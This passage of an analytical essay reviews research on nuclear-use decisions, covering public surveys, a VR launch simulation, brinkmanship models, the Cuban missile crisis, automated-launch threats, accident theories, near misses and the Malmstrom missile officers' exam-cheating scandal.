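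The researchers also asked how important it was that killing 100,000 people was "somehow better" than killing 2 million. People who considered this important were about 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller strike. This is weaker evidence for comparison effects than it appears, because they answered after choosing, and anyone who had just picked the smaller strike had an obvious reason to call the comparison important.

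### The reasons people gave

Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, analysed what the same participants wrote about their second choice, so the study is not an independent replication. They left out the versions in which losses fell from 20,000 to 12,000 and used software to sort 2,422 written answers into ten themes, based on which words tended to occur together. These five themes were the most common apart from one about humanitarian ethics, which was also linked mostly to choosing the ground war.

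| Main theme of the answer | People | Ground war | 100,000 deaths | 2 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack invites others | 553 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Killing innocent people is wrong | 550 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| American lives are worth more | 332 | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| A hard balance between American and Iranian lives | 244 | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Payback | 198 | 18% | 55% | 27% |

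Almost nobody who wrote mainly about setting off further nuclear attacks chose a strike. Many who did choose a strike described a trade between two groups of victims. They may have considered fewer consequences, or chosen first and then looked for reasons, which written answers cannot rule out.

The scenario was open to different readings because the summary gave a figure for American deaths in the ground war but none for Iranian deaths. Someone who assumed that a long invasion would kill hundreds of thousands of Iranians could choose the smaller strike to save lives on both sides, without any numbing. Some comments do claim that the strike would mean fewer deaths for both countries.

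### The Nuclear Biscuit

Survey participants faced no deadline and no attack. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people would do under pressure. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. The participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president and then learns of an incoming nuclear strike. The participant can choose one of three ways to retaliate or decline to respond. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes.

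Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) quotes a New York Times description of a 15-minute window to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles mentions seven minutes to decide, perhaps because the briefing takes up the rest. Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations for the study between September and December 2021, with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

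Accounts differ on what share of participants launched. A press report gives 90% of 79 participants, while Riles gives two-thirds. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian article from December 2021, Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond", which is closer to the higher figure. The record for *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt's archived data (2025), lists transcripts of what participants did and said but gives no totals. The two figures may cover different groups or count different things as a launch. Most participants launched according to both, but neither figure is reliable enough to use as a launch rate.

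Princeton SGS presented the results as a reason to doubt that any president facing an incoming strike would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. The number of launches alone cannot show this, because a participant who felt sure that the attack was real and that the missiles would soon be destroyed might launch without any error in reasoning.

Weiner found that participants afterwards fell back on familiar strategic language and talked more about protecting military assets than about human survival. This looks like the prominence effect, with missiles in place of troops. Participants also launched after hearing that the warning was uncertain and might be a false alarm, although a real president who waited would probably still have the submarines.

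### Putting "do not launch" on the list

A president can always refuse every strike option, but advisers may not mention this. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner gave some people a list of nuclear strikes with different death tolls and gave others the same kind of list with an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

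Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* but give no numbers. They write that many people choose "no launch" when it is an option, and most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. They list the paper on the experiment, by Weiner, Slovic, Kause, Post and Kütt, as a manuscript.

Weiner thinks that people under pressure forget they can reject the whole list. The survey participants may instead have simply been following the rules. Someone who must pick one of three answers and wants none of them will pick the least bad one, which would produce the switch she observed. The Nuclear Biscuit somewhat supports her view, because its participants could decline to respond and few did. But they also faced an incoming attack, so it is unclear whether they forgot they could decline or decided to retaliate.

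Her proposal does not depend on settling this. She wants briefers to present "do not launch" with the same visual and audio support as the strike options. Slovic and his co-authors would add "pause and verify" to the same page. No list of options is neutral, and a prominent option to wait would push some presidents towards waiting. There is a good case for encouraging them to wait, because no one can undo a launch and the change would take almost no money or effort.

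### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

The nuclear taboo is the norm that nuclear weapons must not be used, whatever their military value. A person who followed it strictly would reject the strike just as firmly at 40,000 American deaths as at 100, but half of the participants who considered the smaller strike at 40,000 deaths did not reject it. Weiner told Scientific American that anyone relying on the taboo to prevent nuclear use needs to "rethink".

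That is a slight overstatement. About 70% of all choices in the 2026 study were for the ground war, and about six in seven people rejected a strike when the article did not mention troop losses. The experiments show that many Americans would abandon the norm if keeping it meant large enough losses. The scenario also makes the norm unusually easy to break, because Iran cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons and the strike is certain to work.

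In an experiment by Koch and Wells (2021), summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, a representative sample of Americans was less likely to support a nuclear attack after reading vivid information about its consequences or learning of an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation. As in Sagan and Valentino's survey, participants were more willing to support an attack if the president had made the decision. Much of the restraint in the written answers from 2024 also came from fear of the consequences. This fear may prevent nuclear use as effectively as a taboo does, but it could fail against an enemy that seemed unable to retaliate.

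### Do leaders choose the same way?

None of the large surveys sampled presidents or generals. The closest to an elite sample in the Nuclear Biscuit is its group of Washington policy professionals, but the published launch figures combine them with the students. One survey experiment tested how much public opinion would sway British members of parliament and American and British officials in policy roles. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against countries without nuclear weapons. If real leaders respond the same way, the public's attitudes matter even though the public has no vote on a launch.

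The best evidence that leaders are more restrained than survey participants comes from war games. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of American Cold War games whose players included senior officials. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. No lives were at stake in the games either, so the lack of real consequences cannot fully explain why so many survey participants chose a strike.

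The games differed from the surveys in several ways that could explain the restraint. Players discussed the decision with colleagues and had to face an opponent's next move, while survey participants answered alone, in a story that ended with their choice. The players also knew more about nuclear weapons. But officials playing in front of colleagues may want to look responsible, and a game from the 1960s is weak evidence about a leader today.

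US presidents also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where about 36,000 and 58,000 Americans died. At losses in that range, a third to a half of survey participants chose a strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes the presidents' restraint to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China, and concern about America's reputation, and warns that such defences have faded. They may have, but the study has no comparable earlier survey, so it cannot show that people are more willing to use nuclear weapons now than they were then.

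Hypothetical choices may exaggerate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons, because people may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. But if people drop their humanitarian values when they have to act and defend the action, as Slovic's account of the prominence effect suggests, a survey could make them look more humane than they would be in office. Experiments of this kind cannot show which error is larger, so their percentages are poor estimates of what a leader would do.

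These experiments are much better evidence about differences between conditions. If participants are randomly assigned to see different lists of options, and the groups choose differently, then the lists caused the difference, at least among those participants. Nobody has shown that presidents are unaffected by the list they see, and other people write the book of options that the president receives. Testing officials and military briefers with the same lists would be far more informative than testing another sample of the public.

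Daniel Post, a co-author of the 2026 study who once advised US Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that there is little benefit in leaving a non-urgent decision to the president alone. He would require consultation with the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. This fits the Iranian scenario, in which the president has days or weeks, but would not help a president who has minutes to answer a warning. Consultation would also help only if some of the advisers defended a different aim from the one already on everyone's mind. Advisers whose job is to protect the troops could make the prominence effect worse.

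## How leaders take and create risk in a crisis

Participants in these experiments chose whether to use nuclear weapons. In real crises, leaders have more often had to choose how much risk of nuclear war to run, for example when deciding whether to order their navy to stop another country's ships.

People who rely on an estimate of the probability of nuclear war can also change that probability, whereas a town that uses an earthquake estimate to decide how to build can't change the chance of an earthquake. In the invented world of the first section, leaders ordered nuclear use in one severe crisis out of ten. That rate would fall if leaders read the figure and became more careful, but it would rise if they decided that 10% was low enough to justify a tougher line.

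At one point in the war in Ukraine, US intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). The chance of a collapse depended partly on how much help Ukraine received, so when the US government decided which weapons to send, it was also choosing a level of nuclear risk.

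### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would also destroy the country that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how nuclear powers still put pressure on one another, using what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader takes steps that could lead to a war nobody wants, rather than threatening to start one. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising this shared risk to make an opponent give way.

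Schelling compared the two sides to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. In the retelling by political scientists Pauly and McDermott, neither climber can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel, and the other may give way for fear of an accident. Similarly, a leader who cannot carry out a hundredth of an all-out nuclear war can create a 1% chance of one. An article on History News Network describes this as "using probability to divide a seemingly indivisible threat".

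Schelling's purest real-life example was a fighter pilot flying dangerously close to another aircraft. Leaders can also put forces on alert, move them near the enemy or give local commanders more freedom to act. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy wrote to NATO's top commander that the Soviets had to realise "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". His list of possible steps included a few nuclear strikes meant mainly to demonstrate resolve. He acknowledged in the same letter that the allies would only partly control what followed.

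### How much risk to accept

Suppose a leader can either stand firm or concede. If the leader stands firm, there is a probability p of disaster, and otherwise the opponent gives way. Let W be the value of winning, C the value of conceding and D the value of disaster. Standing firm is better on average if

(1 − p) × W + p × D > C, which means p < (W − C)/(W − D).

If W is 10, C is 0 and D is −990, the limit is 10/1,000, or 1%. The table shows how the limit changes when only the size of the disaster varies.

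| Value of disaster (D) | Highest acceptable risk | Expected loss from disaster at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | 10% | 9 |
| −990 | 1% | 9.9 |
| −9,990 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A larger disaster makes both sides more cautious. Each will concede at a lower risk, so smaller risks become effective threats. When D is −90, a threat has to carry more than a 10% chance of disaster to make an opponent concede, but when D is −990, anything above 1% is enough. This caution is only partly reassuring, because however terrible the disaster, a leader at the limit accepts an expected loss almost as large as the prize (last column).

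Both sides run the same risk, so the side with the higher limit should win. If the opponent values winning at 5 instead of 10, its limit is about 0.5%, and it should back down at a risk of 0.7%. In practice, neither side knows how the other values the outcomes, and nobody can measure the risk in a crisis finely enough to tell 0.5% from 1%. Two leaders who each expect the other to back down first can therefore raise the risk past both limits.

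A leader can also lower the opponent's limit by making it less painful to concede. If an offer raises the opponent's C from 0 to 5 while W stays at 10, the limit falls from 1% to 0.5%. The offer is as persuasive as doubling the risk, without making war more likely.

In the formula, a crisis is a single gamble, but leaders usually take the risk a day at a time. A leader with a limit of 1% might accept a 0.1% risk each day, hoping the opponent will give way before the next. After 30 days, the total risk would be about 3%, which the leader would have refused at the start.

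### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles, and ordered the US Navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine. Pauly and McDermott cite the quarantine as an example of brinkmanship because it pressured Khrushchev by creating a risk that someone would open fire at sea.

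Each leader lacked information that the other had. Kennedy knew that missiles in Cuba could reach American cities, but not about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and battlefield weapons mentioned earlier. Khrushchev knew what he had sent to Cuba, but he did not know whether Kennedy was about to invade. Neither of them controlled everything that their own forces did. Besides the confrontation with the submarine, described earlier, Pauly and McDermott mention these incidents:

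| Event | How it came about | Choice that remained |
|---|---|---|
| An American U-2 spy plane entered Soviet airspace | The pilot was lost | Soviet leaders had to judge whether an attack was coming |
| American fighters took off to meet the U-2, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles | Standard alert procedures put the missiles on board | The pilots had to decide whether to fire if they met Soviet aircraft |
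| A Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba | Officers acted without Moscow's permission | Kennedy had to decide whether to retaliate |
| Warning systems gave several false reports of missiles | The US had hastily set up radars to face south | Officers had to decide whether to believe the reports |

Both U-2 incidents happened on 27 October. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States should bomb any battery that shot down a U-2, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its missiles from Turkey, as long as the removal stayed secret. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the Soviet missiles, and complained that his forces could have mistaken the stray U-2 for a nuclear bomber. Moscow broadcast his reply by radio, which was faster than sending it through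 diplomats.

Fear of losing control seems to have pushed both men towards a deal. In the formula, the events of 27 October raised p for both sides, while the American offer raised the value of conceding for Khrushchev. Pauly and McDermott write that Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk of escalation. This matches the public outcome, but Kennedy also gave something up. The United States also had many more nuclear weapons. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the side with the stronger arsenal is generally willing to risk more, and the Cuban crisis fits his theory as well as it fits Schelling's.

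After the crisis, Kennedy put the odds that it would have led to war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. In the formula, with C at 0 and D at −990, Bundy's estimate of one in 100 would justify standing firm only if winning was worth at least 10. If the chance of nuclear disaster was one in three, winning would have to be worth at least 495, half the size of the loss from nuclear war.

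Kennedy seems unlikely to have valued the removal of the missiles that highly. He may have included non-nuclear war in his odds, or thought that conceding would lead to a worse crisis later, perhaps over Berlin, which would make C much lower than 0. Or the estimate may reflect how the crisis felt rather than a risk he had knowingly accepted.

The peaceful outcome does not show that Kennedy's estimate was too high. A president who thinks the odds of war are close to even has a strong reason to hold his fire and offer a deal, and both steps make war less likely. If Kennedy had shared Bundy's view during the crisis, he might have bombed the battery.

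### Where the chance comes from

Schelling wrote that the uncertainty in a brinkmanship threat must come from "somewhere outside of the threatener's control". Pauly and McDermott object that accidents alone cannot explain why brinkmanship works. After an accident, a leader still has to decide how to respond, and even an accidental nuclear explosion does not become a nuclear war unless someone fires back. A perfectly rational leader would never choose mutual destruction, so an opponent would have little to fear from an accident. In their view, brinkmanship works because real leaders can be angry, frightened or humiliated enough to make that choice, and their opponents know it.

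They identify three sources of risk. The first is accidents, such as when a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The second is a failure of self-control, in which a leader panics, seeks revenge or acts on a false alarm. The third is a lack of control over others. Officers may act without permission, as when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba, or the enemy may react more strongly to a limited attack than the attacker expected.

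Pauly and McDermott go too far in saying that Schelling "discounts humans." They acknowledge that he listed panic, madness, false alarms and misread intentions among the ways a war could start. They add an explanation of how these reactions arise and why they differ from one leader to another. They also claim that leaders keep the final choice, but accept that a leader who has given officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons may have no say in whether they do.

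The political scientist Robert Powell raised a more basic problem. In 1985 he distinguished between a "risk model", in which nobody fully controls escalation, and a "punishment model", in which leaders control it and can keep attacks limited. He argued that once both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, the threat that leaves something to chance depends on a particular irrational act, which he thought so implausible that nothing would be left to chance. Pauly and McDermott agree that the threat depends on someone acting irrationally, but think the history of war makes this quite plausible.

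In a later model, Powell treated the risk as "autonomous", meaning that it grows because the crisis continues. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders often create the risk themselves and must still choose how to respond when something goes wrong. Their criticism is fair for the Cuban missile crisis, where Kennedy ordered the quarantine and then chose not to bomb the battery that had shot down a U-2. But a model can still be useful without this, because the critical-risk formula gives the same limit whether p comes from a radar fault or from a president acting in anger.

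Emotion becomes a bigger problem for the formula when it changes the limit as well as the risk. Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. Suppose that pressure raises the risk in a crisis from 0.5% to 2%. A calm opponent with a limit of 1% would concede. But if the pressure also humiliated the opponent so much that the value of conceding fell from 0 to −20, the limit would rise to 3% and the opponent would stand firm. A model that kept the value of conceding fixed would wrongly predict a concession, when the pressure would actually make the crisis more dangerous.

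Pauly and McDermott have much less evidence that leaders can turn emotion into bargaining power. They illustrate their theory with historical cases but do not test it systematically, and their most detailed case is of a failed attempt. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything, an idea he called the "madman theory". Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace in October 1969, then turned and circled nearby. Nixon also instructed Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control".

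North Vietnamese officials were not fooled. One later said they could see American troops leaving, so Nixon's "stick" was getting smaller. The alert also created danger. Two of the bombers flew so close together that a classified Air Force report called the operation unsafe.

A leader who seemed more convincingly mad might not have done better. An opponent will concede only if conceding is likely to end the danger, and a leader who truly cannot control himself cannot promise that it will. A reputation for anger may therefore strengthen a threat up to a point and ruin it beyond that. Pauly and McDermott recognise the problem and suggest that trust is part of the answer, but their theory does not predict where that point lies.

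### Nuclear threats carried out by a machine

Pauly and McDermott allow one further exception to the rule that a leader must choose nuclear war: a "doomsday machine" that launches automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that such a machine could make threats more credible. They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a computer would carry out a suicidal launch order unless someone had programmed it not to.

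The nearest precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which may still exist in some form. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it would have given launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. The official would still have made the final decision, and the system was meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could instead use automation to support an invasion.

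They tested this idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the MPs' results.

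| Measure | Public: automated compared with human | MPs: automated compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 percentage points higher | 39.1% and 38.5%, no significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | 20% strongly opposed to defying it, compared with 10.9% | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO holds back | About 13 points higher | 28.2% and 26.3%, no significant difference |

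Another survey, of about 1,060 members of the public, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not significantly more willing to back down. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the public finds automated threats more credible, but none that MPs do, and MPs are closer to the people who would decide.

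The MPs' greater willingness to back down is harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates for an untried system, or thought such a system would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The nine-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP also saw both versions, which helps researchers detect small differences but may prompt participants to look for a difference. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning and about four points higher after an explicit threat, whether or not a machine was in charge.

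The public's fear of accidents also complicates the result, because backing down makes sense only if it lowers the risk. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk by about 12 points if NATO defied the threat, but it also raised the perceived risk of an accident by about 13 points if NATO backed down. The difference between the two risks, which is NATO's reason to back down, hardly changed. Participants may have been reacting to a general fear of the machine, and backing down would not necessarily make them safer.

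A real opponent might not believe that the machine existed. Participants learned from British and American intelligence that the system was on, but a real leader could claim to have given up control while secretly keeping a way to cancel the launch. If people thought there was only a 30% chance that the claim was true, and weighed it accordingly, the 12-point gain in credibility would shrink to less than four points. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken the threat, but argue that even a small chance that the system is real could make it somewhat more credible. A state could also demonstrate the system in a test.

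Other objections concern whether anyone could trust such a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites the lack of data from real nuclear wars and the danger of manipulated inputs, which are also problems for warning software. A false report of NATO aircraft would also be far more dangerous if no officer could question it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and they expect many leaders to be reluctant to give up control.

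These leaders would have good reason to hesitate. A leader who automates a launch cannot concede later if the risk turns out to exceed the limit. Automating a launch, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, also works only if the other side sees it happen and can still back down. If two states automated their launches in secret, neither would know that the other could no longer back down.

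## How organisations behave when the disaster never comes

Leaders in a crisis depend on warning centres, missile crews and maintenance teams that have spent decades preparing for a nuclear war. These organisations rehearse their task but never carry it out, so they get little evidence of how well they would do it.

### Always and never

Under the always/never rule, nuclear weapons must work on every valid order and on no other, but many measures that serve one aim harm the other. Suppose a launch officer would obey 1% of invalid orders and fail to carry out 5% of valid ones, and that two officers make their mistakes independently.

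| Who must act | Launch on an invalid order | No launch on a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both officers | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either officer | 1.99% | 0.25% |

Requiring two officers to act makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely, but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. The US Air Force compensates by connecting several crews to the same missiles, so that a launch does not depend on any one crew.

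The same conflict affects equipment. Coded locks on missiles prevent unauthorised launches, but a crew without the right code cannot carry out a valid order. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command avoided this problem for years by setting the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied it.

Keeping weapons ready also creates accidents. Titan II missiles were kept loaded with liquid fuel in their silos so that they could launch quickly. In 1980, near Damascus, Arkansas, a worker dropped a socket that pierced a fuel tank. The missile later exploded, killing one airman and throwing out the warhead, which did not detonate. *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book about the accident, stresses that fallible people in imperfect organisations are unlikely to create an arsenal that is infallible and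 always available.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody can stop a fault from spreading. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system more dangerous by adding to its complexity.

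A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are hazardous but have few serious accidents, to learn what these organisations do well. Their work led to high-reliability theory, the view that good leadership, backup systems, training and a strong safety culture can prevent failures even in dangerous systems.

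In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear operations, using formerly classified archives. Nuclear weapons looked like a good case for high-reliability theory because the military had money, discipline and a strong reason to avoid accidents, and no weapon had ever detonated by mistake. Sagan looked for close calls that this record might have hidden and examined whether the organisations had learned from them.

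He found many close calls. One night in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove out and stopped them by flashing his headlights.

Sagan's most important case is the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling there so that, if the warning radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The plane carried four hydrogen bombs. A fire broke out in the cabin and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The patrol was meant to prevent false alarms, but the crash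 could have caused a very convincing one. If the plane had hit the radar, or a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as they would expect in a Soviet attack.

| What should prevent accidents, according to high-reliability theory | What Sagan found |
|---|---|
| Leaders who put safety first | Commanders also wanted forces ready to fight, and local units had aims of their own |
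| Backup systems | Backups sometimes hid faults or created new ones |
| Strong culture and training | Loyalty to the unit also encouraged people to conceal mistakes |
| Learning from errors | Officials played incidents down, blamed individuals and kept details secret |

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good records and had never claimed that the same practices would guarantee safety anywhere. This is a fair defence of the research, but a guarantee of safety is what would matter most for nuclear weapons, and on his account the research does not offer one.

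The engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues (2009), criticised both schools. They argued that reliability and safety are different, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. They also thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can often simplify a system or give people more time. NORAD's repairs after the false alarms of 1980 support the second point, because a new message format removed a whole class of error.

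The lack of an accidental nuclear war cannot settle the dispute. A supporter of high-reliability theory can count the Wisconsin incident as a success because an officer stopped the planes, while a supporter of Perrow can say the officer was lucky to reach them in time. Perrow's theory also gives no failure rate. A system that caused a war once in a thousand years, on average, would fit the theory and would probably have got through the past 81 years without one. Sagan's narrower findings, that safety measures had dangerous side effects and that the organisations learned slowly from their mistakes, have much better support than any prediction that war is inevitable.

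### When a near miss feels like a success

Organisations learn slowly partly because near misses end well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses as successes and feel safer after them. Hellman, by contrast, treated near misses as evidence that the risk of nuclear war was higher than the peaceful record implied.

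In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a likely sandstorm. All of them learned that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, but only one group learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. In a later article for *Harvard Business Review*, Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen reported that about three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

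Some of that difference could be reasonable. A rover with a 40% chance of failure in each storm would survive three storms only about 22% of the time (0.6³), so a driver who doubted the 40% figure should lower it a little after three safe trips. But three safe trips are far too little evidence to justify such a large change in behaviour, especially when the participants had statistics about the risk in front of them.

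How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to the next threat. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people's reactions to hurricanes threatening a house and a cruise, and to a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks the next time if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

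Official accounts can present a nuclear false alarm as a success or as a near miss. Hart and Goldwater emphasised that people had caught the errors of June 1980, while GAO emphasised how close the false warnings came to causing a crisis. Hart and Goldwater's account is accurate but more likely to make readers complacent. Investigators could guard against this by listing what could have made the incident end badly, such as an officer reaching the runway a minute later.

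### Rare targets are easier to miss

Rarity also makes people who watch for danger more likely to miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a more extreme result from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

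*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same effect in professionals who had just completed their training. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

Their analysis also helps explain the effect, because it found that searchers could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift is probably exaggerated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on lapses of attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which is based on an experiment with 60 people.

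Demanding more evidence for a rare event is partly correct, as Bayes' rule shows. Let p be the chance that a target is present, F the cost of a false report and M the cost of a miss. Reporting a target is worthwhile only if the evidence is more likely when a target is present than when it is absent by a factor of more than

((1 − p)/p) × (F/M).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a target is present, and missing it would be as bad as a false report. Any evidence that is more likely with a target than without one is then enough to justify a report. If the chance falls to 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely with a target as without one. But if a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false report, the evidence again only has to be more likely with a target than without one. When an officer only has to ask a colleague to check a reading, a false report does very little harm, and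 the caution that people learn from rare targets is a mistake.

The experiments are a poor model of a mass missile attack, which would set off alarms rather than be hard to spot in a cluttered image. They are more relevant to subtle faults, such as a sensor that has stopped updating or a display that differs slightly from its source. These faults are also rare, and an officer who misses one may believe a false alarm.

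### The missile officers' exams

Missile crews show their competence through exams and exercises because they cannot show it in a nuclear war. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared exam answers. According to the Flathead Beacon, the exams tested how officers handled emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. The Air Force initially suspended 34 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers, although it could not substantiate the allegations against nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*.

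The pass mark on the ICBM officers' exams was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and pressed for perfect scores. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* reports that officers sent one another answers in text messages and photos, possibly from November 2011 to November 2013. On a hypothetical 30-question exam, an officer with a 97% chance of getting each question right would pass 99% of the time but score 100% only 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). A demand for perfect scores would put even a very competent officer under pressure to cheat.

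The retest suggests that most missile officers knew the material. Of the 472 who took it across the force, 95.6% passed, in line with earlier years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. That figure does not show how the officers who cheated would have done without help.

In passages quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, investigators blamed leaders for demanding high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the bomber and missile forces, described a "zero-defect standard" that led commanders to micromanage their crews. The Air Force suspected three of the four officers at the centre of the cheating of drug offences, and Wilson told reporters that the cheating would probably not have happened if those three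 had been removed.

Both explanations could be true. A few officers may have started the cheating, but that does not explain why so many others joined in or kept quiet. Rarity cannot be the only cause, because people also cheat in professions that deal with real cases every day. But rarity does make the problem harder to detect. A hospital whose surgeons cheated in their exams might notice when patients did badly, while a missile force has almost nothing to go by except exams and exercises.

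The Air Force responded by recording only whether officers passed or failed, which reduces the incentive to chase perfect scores. It also said it would rely more on field evaluations of how crews perform. But field evaluations are also rehearsals, and crews can learn what the evaluators look for.

### Why people stop checking a machine that works

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, has a similar origin. Someone who has checked a machine hundreds of times without finding a mistake has little reason to expect one the next time. In a 2016 review of earlier studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

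A better machine can therefore make the combined system worse. The chance of an uncaught error is

P(uncaught error) = P(machine is wrong) × P(person misses the error).

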